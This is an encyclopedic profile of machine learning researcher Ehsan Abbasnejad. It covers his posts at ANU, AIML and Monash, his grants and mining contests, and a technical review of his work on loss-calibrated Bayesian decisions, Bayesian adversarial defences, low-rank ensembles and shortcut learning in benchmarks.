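# Ehsan Abbasnejad: career and research in machine learning

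## Career, posts and public statements

Ehsan Abbasnejad is a machine learning researcher and associate professor in the Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence at Monash University in Melbourne. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, then worked for years at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML), a university research institute in Adelaide where he still holds an affiliate post. His papers cover decisions under uncertainty, models that score well on tests but fail on unfamiliar data, and, more recently, adapting and examining large pre-trained models.

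Machine learning means building programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. The examples a program learns from are its training data. Researchers hold back other examples, called test data, to measure how well the program does after training. Most current systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights. Training changes these weights step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. A pre-trained model is a large model that its makers train on broad data and that they or others later adapt to particular tasks.

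Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from a model's training data. In mineral exploration, a field Abbasnejad has worked in, a network might learn to predict copper deposits from magnetic and gravity surveys of one region. If the test data come from the same region, a good score is weak evidence of how well the network will do a thousand kilometres away, where the rock is different.

### Doctorate and research posts

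Scott Sanner supervised Abbasnejad at ANU. During his doctorate, Abbasnejad was also a graduate researcher at National ICT Australia (NICTA), according to his staff entry at the University of Adelaide. NICTA, a national research centre, has since become Data61, part of the science agency CSIRO. His thesis, *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning* (2017), is about how a program can choose well when it must first learn what its user wants.

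Records differ on when Abbasnejad finished his doctorate. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Annual Report 2023* and a lab page at the Australian National University (ANU) both date it to 2015, but ANU's thesis repository lists the thesis under 2017, with a note that he deposited it on 28 June of that year. Both years may be right, since a repository date need not be the date of the degree. Conference papers matching the thesis's three contributions came out between 2013 and 2015, so he had probably done most of the research by 2015. For the thesis itself, 2017 is the safer year to cite.

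He also held research posts at Microsoft Research, Xerox Research and NEC Labs America. Abbasnejad places all three before AIML on an older version of his web page but gives no dates or job titles, so it is unclear how long he worked in industry or what he worked on.

### Adelaide, then Monash

No profile of him gives the date he joined AIML. The institute opened in late 2017, and he was probably working in Adelaide at about that time or slightly before. In 2017 he published a paper with Anton van den Hengel, now the institute's chief scientist, and the first doctoral student on his own list started that year. An undated speaker profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Adelaide, which would fit a start below the rank of lecturer.

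By 2023 he was a senior lecturer in what AIML describes as the largest university machine learning group in Australia, with more than 190 members. He held a Future Making Fellowship there from 2022 to 2025. He was also a principal researcher and team leader in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, a programme within AIML that the Australian Department of Education set up in 2020 with A$20 million over four years. AIML's 2023 annual report lists him as a senior lecturer on one page and an associate professor on another. His older page may explain the discrepancy, since he described "Senior Lecturer" there as equivalent to a North American associate professor.

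Abbasnejad's title as a director at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) differs across three sources. He was "Director of Responsible Machine Learning" on his older page, which lists papers from 2024, and "Director for Responsible AI" in the institute's *AIML Newsletter* (2024). On his current page, he writes that he was "Director of Probabilistic AI" before Monash. These could be successive names for one job or separate jobs, and there is no published description of the duties to settle it, so it would be unwise to read much into the titles.

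There is no published starting date for the Monash post either, but the University of Adelaide still presented him as one of its fellows in late October 2024, and his web page listed him at Monash by June 2025. He is now the department's Director for Foundational Machine Learning & Reasoning, and Monash's research portal lists him as accepting doctoral students. His remaining post at Adelaide is listed as "adjunct" on his own page and "affiliate" on Monash's.

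The Adelaide employer's name also changes, because the University of Adelaide merged with the University of South Australia to form Adelaide University, which began operating in January 2026. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning warned in its *AIML external newsletter spring 2025* (2025) that staff profiles and news articles from the old website might not all be on the new one at launch.

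### Collaborators

Almost all of Abbasnejad's papers are joint work, and in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. His older page lists 42 selected papers from 2013 to 2024. He is first author of ten, none later than 2020. The later papers mostly have a student or colleague as lead author, which is common for a researcher who has come to run a group.

Damien Teney co-authored eleven of the 42 papers and was the lead author of eight. Their joint papers are mainly about why models fail to generalise to data unlike their training data.

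Damith Ranasinghe is a co-author of seven papers, mostly about attacks on neural networks and defences against them. Two of Abbasnejad's doctoral students, Bao Gia Doan and Viet Quoc Vo, led six of them. The collaborations with Teney and Ranasinghe are both recent. ML Anthology's publication index *Abbasnejad, Ehsan* includes a 2025 paper by Doan, with Teney, Ranasinghe and Abbasnejad among the co-authors.

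Van den Hengel co-wrote fifteen of the papers. He leads the Centre for Augmented Reasoning and is chief scientist of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML). Javen Qinfeng Shi co-wrote thirteen and collaborated with Abbasnejad on much of the applied work below. By 2025 Shi was a professor and director of the Responsible AI Research Centre, an A$20 million venture of AIML, Data61 and the South Australian government. AIML's *2023–2025 Research Outcomes and Impact* lists these posts. AIML's director has since left, as Adelaide University announced in *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026).

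### Grants and applied projects

The Australian Research Council, a government funding body, awarded Abbasnejad and Shi A$544,551 for a project named *Learning to Reason in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The project aims to enable such programs to work out what would have happened had they acted differently (counterfactual reasoning) and to anticipate the outcome of an action before taking it. Abbasnejad says the grant is for exploring "imagination" in reinforcement learning.

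AIML lists this grant under 2023 in one report and under 2024 in the next, probably because the council announces grants the year before the funding starts. AIML also lists its 2026 grants from the same council under 2025, which fits this explanation.

A second project applies machine learning to electricity grids. Supply varies more as a grid carries more wind and solar power, so operators want some control over consumption, to match it to production, and storage for the hours of low demand. According to the University of Adelaide's *Funding for more resilient data-driven electricity grids* (2024), the Franco-Australian Centre for Energy Transition gave researchers in Adelaide and at the Université Grenoble-Alpes more than A$350,000 over two years to work on this. The Adelaide researchers were to model how people consume power. AIML's newsletter congratulated Abbasnejad by name on the project,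 but the university's announcement lists him as a member of the Adelaide team, and Anna Ma-Wyatt, a professor at the university, spoke for the team. The sum covers both universities, not just his own work.

Two smaller projects date from the same years. In September 2023 the Singapore-based security company Certis engaged AIML for six months to study how technology could spot anomalies and threats in public places. The work, which Abbasnejad led with Qi Wu and Yuankai Qi, included training software to recognise what passengers usually carry through transport hubs. CSIRO's Next Generation Graduates Program accepted an honours course on vision models that keep learning and adapting as conditions change. Abbasnejad writes on his page that he won this funding, while AIML names six people for it, with Feras Dayoub first.

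Abbasnejad's best-documented applied work is in mining. In 2019 the company OZ Minerals ran the Explorer Challenge, a contest to predict the location of new deposits in its Mount Woods area in northern South Australia. About a thousand people from 62 countries worked through more than six terabytes of exploration data. DeepSightX, a team led by Shi, came second and won A$200,000, according to the University of Adelaide's *University team predicts mineral deposits using AI* (2019). Abbasnejad was one of eleven named members, who included geoscientists from two consulting firms. The team built interactive tools for the geologists to explore the data, combined models of mineral systems with neural networks, and submitted a drilling plan. The prize was for this plan, and drilling of the top targets was due by the end of 2019.

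DeepSightX entered another contest in 2020, the South Australian government's Gawler Challenge, which covered a region of about 440,000 square kilometres where young sediments hide most of the older rock. More than 2,200 people took part. The team developed six machine learning methods. Some fitted into geologists' existing surveying process. Others learned a direct link between cheap, plentiful sensor readings and the few expensive drill holes, and used it to predict what lay where nobody had drilled. The University of Adelaide reported in *AI technology creates new maps to predict high value copper and other mineral deposits* (2020) that DeepSightX received a merit award.

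Abbasnejad's own page lists a "merit prize" from July 2020 but attributes it to the OZ Minerals contest. This is probably the Gawler award under the wrong name, although the month does not match. The South Australian Government's *Next Generation Mineral Systems maps* dates the announcement of the winners to 15 September.

According to Monash's profile, he was part of teams "winning multiple competitions in computer vision, mining, and manufacturing". The mining results on record are a second prize and a merit award. His page also lists him as a finalist in the Bushfire Data Quest of August 2020. AIML has since described an entry to that event, made with the University of the Sunshine Coast, as the winning project. The entrants trained a network on satellite images of more than 120 burn sites, along with temperature and humidity data, to predict where and how far a fire would travel. AIML's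 account does not name him, so he may have been on another team.

He has also published on energy. Two 2021 papers, with Mehdi Neshat as lead author, are about forecasting wind speed and wind turbine output. One of them uses the Lillgrund offshore wind farm as a case study.

### Standing in the field

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, where area chairs each oversee the reviewing of a batch of submissions and recommend which to accept. Abbasnejad has been an area chair since 2023 for NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, and for CVPR and WACV, which cover computer vision. He became an area chair for ICML, another general conference, in 2024. These appointments are a fair sign that organisers trust his judgement of other people's papers, though large conferences need many area chairs.

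In 2024 he was a finalist for AI Academic/Researcher of the Year at the first Australian AI Awards, run by the trade publisher Momentum Media. Amin Beheshti of Macquarie University won the category on 6 November (Space Connect, *Winners unveiled for Australian AI awards 2024*, 2024).

### Public statements

Abbasnejad's writing for a general audience is short and mostly about his research interests. He says he works on "deep neural networks, their biases and limitations", on pre-trained models, and on ways to adopt and steer them better. He also says he is "passionate about machine learning and its real-world applications". He offers prospective students projects on understanding machine learning models, on problems that combine several kinds of data, and on reinforcement learning.

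AIML puts more weight on safety in its summaries of his work. In its 2024 newsletter, under the heading "Responsible AI", the institute described his research as aimed at making AI models safer and more reliable. It also said his team was trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks and was exploring uses in healthcare, agriculture and energy management. Its annual report for 2023 lists "responsible ML" among his interests, along with generalisation to out-of-distribution data. These descriptions are his employer's, and the newsletter mentions safety together with reliability. Neither document links his work to a position on risks from advanced AI or on what governments should do about them.

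The newsletter entry also pointed readers to AIML's series of video interviews with its academics. Web and news searches found no interview with him and no remarks by him on AI risk or regulation. However, the University of Adelaide's staff directory listed him as an expert available to journalists on artificial intelligence, machine learning and generative models, so he may well have spoken to the press on other matters.

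Abbasnejad could have spoken about policy on several occasions. Four senior AIML members appeared before a South Australian parliamentary committee on AI in September 2023, where regulation was one of the subjects, but AIML's account does not name them. Two months later, AIML and an Australian academy of engineering published a collection of papers on responsible AI, but he is not among its authors. In November 2026, Monash released its experts' comments on AI safety mandates proposed by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) carried the comments, but it remains unclear whether Abbasnejad was one of the experts.

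## Making decisions under uncertainty

Abbasnejad argues in both his thesis and his later Bayesian papers that a system should represent what it does not know as probabilities and use them to decide what to do. Acting as if the most likely state of the world were certain works badly when an unlikely state would cause serious harm. For example, a robot that assigns 98% probability to open floor ahead should still not roll forward if the other 2% is for a stairwell.

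Bayesian decision theory makes this precise. Write θ for the state of the world, p(θ) for its probability, and u(θ, a) for the utility function, which gives the value of action a in each possible state. The expected utility of an action is

EU(a) = ∫ u(θ, a) p(θ) dθ

The expected value of an action is the sum, over all states, of the action's value in each state times the probability of that state. The optimal action is the one with the highest expected value.

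Abbasnejad works on two obstacles to using this standard theory. First, a recommender system has to learn its user's utility function from the user's choices. He therefore puts a probability distribution over utility functions as well as states, and averages over both. Second, the expected utility integral often takes too much computation to evaluate.

### Learning preferences from communities

The thesis's first contribution is a way to learn many users' utility functions from pairwise choices, such as choosing one car over another. In the model, a user whose hidden utilities for two items are u₁ and u₂ picks the first with probability Φ((u₁ − u₂)/α), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how noisy people's choices are. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%, and if they differ greatly, the choice is nearly certain.

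The utilities come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that lets a program estimate an unknown function and how uncertain that estimate is. Users with similar features get similar utilities, and so do similar items. The method becomes slow as the dataset grows, because with n users and m items it has to invert a matrix with nm rows, and the computation grows with the cube of that number. Even 60 users and 10 cars produce 600 rows.

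Abbasnejad's remedy is to assume that users fall into communities, and that everyone in a community shares one utility function over the items. The matrix for a community then needs only m rows. Nobody has to fix the number of communities in advance, because the model uses a Dirichlet process, a distribution over groupings that always leaves some chance of a new group. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

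- Estimate each community's utility function from its current members' choices.
- Reassign each user at random, favouring communities that are already large and whose utility function predicts that user's choices well.

Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues published the method in 2013 as *Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*. The thesis reports three tests, each using 60% of the choices for learning and 40% for testing. On artificial data with 60 users in four communities, the algorithm recovered all four communities and predicted every test choice, while the full model predicted 95%. On a public dataset of preferences among ten kinds of sushi, the algorithm found eight communities and predicted 62.0% of test choices, compared with 62.1% for the full model. For the third test, Abbasnejad recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk,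 an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare ten cars. The algorithm found seven communities, only one of which preferred hybrids, and predicted 64.2% of test choices, compared with 64.0% for the full model.

Grouping barely reduces accuracy, and on the sushi data it cuts the time from 2.10 seconds to 0.09. This is about 23 times faster, though the text of the thesis describes it as two orders of magnitude. Neither model predicts real people especially well, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

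### Keeping only what the decision needs

The second contribution, which he also published in 2013, with Edwin Bonilla and Sanner, shrinks the preference model further. A common way to reduce the computation a Gaussian process needs is to keep only part of the data, and one popular method, the informative vector machine, keeps the part that reduces uncertainty most. Abbasnejad objects that some uncertainty has no bearing on the decision. For example, a shop that wants to recommend one car does not need to know which of two disliked cars a customer would rank last.

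Abbasnejad's "valuable vector machine" selects items for each user by their expected loss on the task. One version favours items with a good chance of beating the current best. Another favours items with high estimated utility and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the model keeps poorly understood items that might turn out to be excellent. With a different choice of loss, the method becomes a version of the informative vector machine.

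On artificial data, the version with the uncertainty bonus predicted perfectly from very few items. On choices among web links from a Facebook app, both versions matched or beat the informative vector machine once they kept at least 30% of the items. On the car data they did better throughout, though identifying a user's single favourite car still took a large share of the items. The method reduces the computation needed for prediction but not for learning, because it has to compute the full posterior (the distribution over utilities given the data) before discarding parts of it.

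### Loss-calibrated sampling

The third contribution is the most general, and it applies even when the utility function is known. When the integral for expected utility is too hard to compute, the usual approach is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws states at random from p(θ) and averages each action's utility over them. Most draws land in probable states, but the actions may be almost equally good there and differ greatly only in a state that rarely comes up.

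Suppose action A always yields a utility of 10, while action B yields 11 with probability 0.98 and −100 in a rare state with probability 0.02. A is better, because its expected utility is 10 and B's is 0.98 × 11 − 0.02 × 100 = 8.78. But 20 ordinary samples have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of missing the rare state, in which case B appears to yield 11 and is chosen. If the rare state were drawn once, B's average would fall to 5.45 and A would be chosen instead.

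Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner (2015), in *Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection*, derive a better distribution to draw from. With two actions, the rule in the thesis is to sample each state in proportion to p(θ) × |u(θ, A) − u(θ, B)|. In the example, the common state gets 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 and the rare one 0.02 × 110 = 2.2, so the rare state makes up 2.2/3.18, or about 69%, of the draws.

This would badly exaggerate the danger without a correction. The correction is to multiply the utilities in each draw by p(θ)/q(θ), where q is the new sampling distribution. A common draw gets a weight of 3.18 and a rare one a weight of about 0.029. After weighting, each common draw adds 3.18 to B's total lead over A, and each rare draw takes away 110 × 0.029, which is also 3.18. The choice comes down to whether more than half the draws are rare. With 20 draws, B wins about 2% of the time and ties about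 4% of the time, compared with 67% before. (The theorem assumes that no utility is negative. Adding 100 to every payoff satisfies this and leaves all the differences as they were.)

The derivation starts from regret, the expected utility lost by acting on an estimate. Regret is at most the probability of a wrong choice times the gap in utility between the best and worst actions, and at least that probability times the gap between the best and second best. With two actions these gaps are the same, so reducing regret is the same as reducing the probability of a mistake. That probability is hard to minimise directly, so the thesis bounds it. The bound depends on the sampling distribution only through the variance of the estimated differences in utility, which the sampling rule above keeps low.

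The bound in the main chapter is weak. In the example, it guarantees only that the chance of a mistake is at most 99.997%, even with unlimited samples. An alternative derivation in the appendix, with the best choice of its free constant, lowers this limit to 22% for 20 loss-calibrated samples and 89% for 20 ordinary ones. Abbasnejad writes that the bounds for several actions are not very tight. The method's results in tests support it better than these bounds do.

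The first tests simulate a power plant, where a program must decide from uncertain temperatures whether to leave a generator on or turn it off. In three versions with a single temperature, loss-calibrated sampling needed far fewer samples than ordinary sampling to choose as reliably. Abbasnejad then raised the number of temperatures to 100 and allowed 200 samples. Ordinary sampling never found the better action, while loss-calibrated sampling found it only some of the time. Choosing at random between the two actions would be right half the time, so the ordinary samples must have been misleading, as in the example above.

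In the other test, a simulated robot on a map must reach a charger and avoid a staircase by moving forward, backward, left or right. The room is symmetrical, so the robot's belief about its position is split between its true location and the opposite end. Loss-calibrated sampling concentrated on positions near the charger, where the choice of move mattered, and found the best move after only a few samples.

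These results count samples, not computing time, and the new distribution is usually harder to sample from. In practice the program has to take a random walk through the states, which gives correlated samples, while the derivation assumes independent ones. The method also needs p(θ) and u(θ, a) to be right, and it will find a rare disaster only if the designer included it in the model.

### Bayesian neural networks and adversarial examples

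Abbasnejad's later work moved to neural networks. His *Publications* page lists a 2019 paper that uses uncertainty to choose which question a program should ask next, an approach still close to his thesis. In the papers with Ranasinghe's group, the unknown quantity is the network's weights, and there is no separate utility function.

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a posterior over weights and averages its predictions over the settings that fit the data. Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible for all but very small networks, so the group approximates it with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains several copies of the network at once. Each step moves the copies towards a better fit and pushes them apart so that they do not all settle on the same solution.

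The first use was defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. The standard defence is adversarial training, which searches at each step for the small change to a training image that does the most damage, then trains the network on the altered image. In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) argue that diverse copies of a network are harder to attack because they are unlikely to share the same weakness, whereas a single network has only one decision boundary to exploit. Their tests support this, since altered images that took one copy's accuracy to 0% mostly failed against the others.

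They also add a term to the training objective that penalises any difference in "information gain" between an image and its altered version. Information gain is the entropy of the copies' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, which is roughly how much the copies disagree. The intuition is that a robust network should respond only to the image's real content.

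The paper's title refers to this bound on the gap between the error rate on altered images, R_adv, and on the originals, R:

|R_adv − R| ≤ 1 − E[exp(r − λ|ΔIG|)]

Here r measures how well the predictions on the two versions agree. It is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the network assigns full confidence to the same class on both. ΔIG is the difference in information gain, and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. The bound justifies training for agreement but not the information gain term, because subtracting a positive number inside the exponential can only make the right-hand side larger. The bound is tightest at λ = 0, where the term disappears. An appendix gives a version that looks tighter, but one step is invalid because it replaces a valid upper bound with a smaller quantity.

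The case for the term therefore rests on experiments, which support it fairly well. The team tested on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using an attack that can change each pixel by up to 3.5% of its range. The attack follows the average gradient over the copies, so it suits a Bayesian network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 31.1% for standard adversarial training, 37.7% for an earlier Bayesian defence called Adv-BNN and 50.2% for the new method. On STL-10, the figures were 27.4%, 31.4% and 48.2%. The new method was also the most accurate on unaltered images.

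On STL-10, replacing Adv-BNN's approximation with SVGD raised accuracy under attack from 31.4% to 36.6%, and adding the information gain term raised it to 48.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the information gain term, which the theory does not support. The introduction's claim that the risk on altered images is "now the same" as on the originals is also too strong, since the method scored 83.6% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, more than 33 points above its score under attack.

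Some defences look strong only because they hide the gradients that an attacker needs. To check for this, the team tried an attack that uses no gradients. It did less damage than the main attack, leaving accuracy at 78.9% on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with a genuine defence.

*Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to malware detection on a dataset of more than 20 million samples, and reported a margin of up to 15% against stronger attacks.

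### Bella and the cost of several copies

The 2022 defence trains ten copies of a network, which is practical for a small image classifier but takes too many computing resources for a large pre-trained model. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024) reduce the resources needed by sharing one pre-trained model among all the copies. The shared weights stay fixed, and each copy learns only a restricted update to each weight matrix, a technique called low-rank adaptation. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank-4 update, each copy learns 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

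Five full copies of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, have 567 million trainable weights and take up 2,222 megabytes of storage. Five Bella copies have 1.84 million trainable weights and take up 439 megabytes, barely more than a single network. A hundred Bella copies fit into 5.19 gigabytes of memory, which is less memory than three full copies use.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Every column except the first uses five copies. An ensemble here means copies without the repulsion that SVGD adds.

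| Dataset | Single network | Full ensemble | Full SVGD | Bella ensemble | Bella SVGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.86 | 97.26 | 97.56 | 97.32 | 97.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.14 | 86.65 | 87.03 | 86.02 | 87.63 |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue slides) | 90.25 | 93.29 | 93.98 | 93.11 | 93.61 |
| DomainNet (photos and artwork) | 69.75 | 82.96 | 83.66 | 80.34 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet | 76.87 | 78.93 | 79.36 | 77.29 | 78.24 |

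Bella keeps most of the benefit of several full copies with about 0.3% of the trainable weights. It scores a point or two lower on the two hardest datasets, and Doan and colleagues also report that full copies resisted adversarial attacks slightly better.

The team reports gains on LLaVA, a much larger model that answers questions about images, but this is weak evidence for Bella. According to the appendix, the software made Bella hard to apply to LLaVA, so the team simulated it by fine-tuning the whole model several times with different settings. The experiment shows that averaging several versions can help a model of that size, but it does not test Bella's efficient way of producing them.

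### Do simpler methods do as well?

The main alternative to these methods is a plain ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different starting points, without a posterior or repulsion between the networks. Standard adversarial training of a single network is another defence against attacks and takes even less computation.

The rival view is mostly right about accuracy. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles usually do better in practice than two other common Bayesian approximations. In their table, SVGD beats the matching ensemble every time, but by only 0.25 to 1.6 points, which is often less than the spread between runs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a full ensemble scored 84.6%, compared with 83.8% for Bella with SVGD and 78.5% for a single network. Someone who has the resources to run full copies of the network would do better on those images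 with a plain ensemble than with Bella.

The case for the Bayesian approach is stronger on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration matters for the original claim because an expected utility is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. On CIFAR-10, the average calibration error was 8.1 for a single network, 2.5 for a full ensemble and 0.55 for full SVGD. SVGD's advantage over the ensemble was smaller on the other three datasets compared, between 0.3 and 1.8.

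The 2022 paper's evaluation on adversarial examples is incomplete because it compares ten copies of a network with one adversarially trained network, but not with a plain ensemble of ten. Some of the improvement could therefore come from averaging. The benefit of the information gain term is harder to attribute to averaging, since the results with and without it both use SVGD. But that term only measures disagreement between copies, so it might work in an ensemble too.

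New attacks have also appeared since the 2022 defence was tested. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes tests with one that Feng and colleagues published in 2024. Its experiments use handwritten digits and two small regression datasets, and some of its Bayesian networks train on an even mix of clean and attacked data. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) also builds on adversarial training and derives rigorous guarantees for a posterior under attack, but only for linear regression. Both papers combine adversarial training with Bayesian methods, and both use models far smaller than the ones Bella adapts.

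## Why high test scores can mislead

In visual question answering, a program answers questions about a photograph. In the datasets for this task, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is yes, so a program can usually get them right by always answering yes, even if it ignores the photograph. The test questions normally come from the same annotators as the training questions and have the same imbalance, so the program's test score looks good.

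A pattern like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere, is called a shortcut. Damien Teney and Abbasnejad argue in their joint papers, several of them written with Anton van den Hengel, that neural networks learn shortcuts readily and that a test on data from the same source as the training data often cannot detect them.

### A benchmark for catching shortcuts

One remedy is to test on data where the shortcut fails. The VQA-CP benchmark does this by rearranging an older dataset, VQA v2. It groups the questions into 65 types by their first few words and gives each type a different mix of answers in the training and test sets. For example, a type of question usually answered "yes" in training tends to be answered "no" in the test set.

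Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three faults in how researchers used the VQA-CP benchmark. Most methods exploited the known relation between its training and test sets, in which common training answers become rare test answers. Most researchers also tuned their methods on the test set, because the benchmark has no separate set for tuning. And they measured accuracy on familiar data only after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, so this was the accuracy of a different model from the one tested on VQA-CP.

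To show how much these faults matter, the team built deliberately useless methods. One picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question. Another takes a standard model and discards its first choice. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Yes/no, VQA-CP test | Number, VQA-CP test | Yes/no, familiar data | Number, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
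| Standard model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 79.5 | 49.6 |
| Standard model, first choice struck out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 44.1 | 25.0 |
| Random answers, rare ones favoured | 83.3 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 11.1 |

Random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where the best published score was 72.8%, and on number questions, where it was 31.1%. On the remaining questions, which have many possible answers, the random method scored 0.02%. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods on those harder questions and also testing the same trained model on 8,000 questions held out from the training set.

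This is strong evidence that the benchmark could be gamed, though it doesn't show that every earlier method was worthless. A mild version of one common technique raised accuracy on the harder questions from 44.0% to 46.0%, while lowering accuracy on familiar data by about two points. The paper's statement of contributions credits Teney with the methods and experiments, and Abbasnejad with work on the background section and editing.

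Abbasnejad had himself led a paper on the same problem earlier that year. *Counterfactual Vision and Language Learning* (Abbasnejad, Teney and colleagues, 2020) argues that question-answering models do surprisingly well on small datasets partly because they exploit bias in the data. Abbasnejad and his colleagues propose training on counterfactuals, such as other questions that someone could have asked about the same images. They generate these with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. In general, such a model yields a counterfactual in three steps: infer the unobserved causes behind a real example, change one variable, and recompute the rest.

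Abbasnejad and colleagues report that the extra examples improve generalisation. The idea is sensible because a shortcut becomes less useful in training once the examples include cases where it fails. But the quality of the simulated examples is limited by the quality of the causal model used to produce them. The critique of VQA-CP lists this paper among attempts to improve robustness on that benchmark, and for the reasons above, a gain there would be weak evidence of robustness by itself.

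### Training models to use different patterns

A network may take a shortcut even when the same data contains a better pattern. The usual explanation is the simplicity bias, the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on the simplest predictive pattern available. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) measure a pattern's simplicity by how few straight pieces a classifier needs to draw the boundary between classes.

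Their clearest test uses collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a digit from a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the pictures is enough to predict the label, but in each of the four test sets only one picture predicts it. The team trained 32 ordinary networks from different starting points. Even the best scored only 50% to 51% on three of the test sets, where guessing would give 50%, though it scored 99.7% on the one for handwritten digits. The networks had learned nothing useful about the other three pictures.

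The proposed method trains many models at once and adds a penalty when two of them respond to the same features. The training objective is to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

Here Lᵢ is model i's error on the training data, hₖ is the k-th training example, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇gᵢ lists how much the model's top score changes when each input feature changes slightly. Suppose the input has two features, one for the digit and one for the vehicle. If two models have the gradient (2, 0), they both rely on the digit and the penalty term is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. If the second model has the gradient (0, 2) instead, the term is zero. Both models can still fit the training data, but their predictions diverge on examples further from it.

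With 96 models, the best on each test set scored 95.8% on handwritten digits, 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on vehicles. The same kind of network scored 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% respectively when the team made the relevant picture the only useful one in training, so the method captured most of the useful information in each type of picture.

The gains were much smaller on ordinary images. In one dataset, the model must identify the activity in a photograph, and the setting changes between training and test, for example from climbing on rock to climbing on ice. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, but two existing techniques reached 67.0%. On PACS, which tests whether a model can recognise objects in an unfamiliar visual style, the best model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

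These figures are for the best model in each collection, which the team chose by its test score. This is awkward because their earlier paper criticised others for choosing models on the test set. They argue that they were measuring what a good selection method could find, and that selection needs extra information anyway because familiar data cannot show which pattern is right. They also took the model that scored best on paintings in PACS and tested it on a different dataset. It scored 79.7 out of 100, compared with 74.6 for the best ordinary model, so its advantage was probably not luck.

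### When the data fit many models

Underspecification occurs when many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data. The collages are an extreme case. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found it in every application they examined, across computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

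In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) try to measure underspecification. They take the largest set of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but almost always disagree with each other on out-of-distribution data. They define the degree of underspecification as the volume of this set divided by the volume of all the models that the chosen architecture allows. Taken literally, this definition fails for the yes-or-no tasks it is meant for. Two models that both disagree with a third must agree with each other, so the set can never hold more than two models. In practice, the team loosens the condition and requires only that the models' predictions respond independently to small changes in the input.

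The paper also fixes a weakness in the earlier penalty. An image has so many pixels that models can satisfy the penalty by each relying on a few different pixels, which doesn't help on real images. The new method therefore also penalizes sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. It needs unlabelled images to learn which changes do occur, preferably images of the kind the model will be used on.

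On the collages, eight models were now enough. After further training and some merging of the best models, the average over the four test sets was 85.4%, just below the ceiling of 85.5%. The older penalty reached 79.2% with 128 models. However, the unlabelled images included those in the test sets, so the method used information that an ordinary network is not given.

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. Models classify tissue images as tumour or normal, and the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. The best of the team's 12 models averaged 82.5% on images from the new hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. The team had kept the main network fixed and retrained only its last layer, so the network must already have extracted useful features that its original last layer did not use. An existing method, NoisyStudent, scored higher, at 86.7%.

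Someone still has to pick the right model, but a small sample of images from the new hospital may be enough to do so. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of that hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on the sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the hospital's images as a whole.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

If underspecification is common, a high score on familiar data should be a poor guide to performance on out-of-distribution data. The best evidence against that prediction comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on out-of-distribution data. After they rescaled the axes to stretch both ends of the accuracy range, the points fell close to a straight line.

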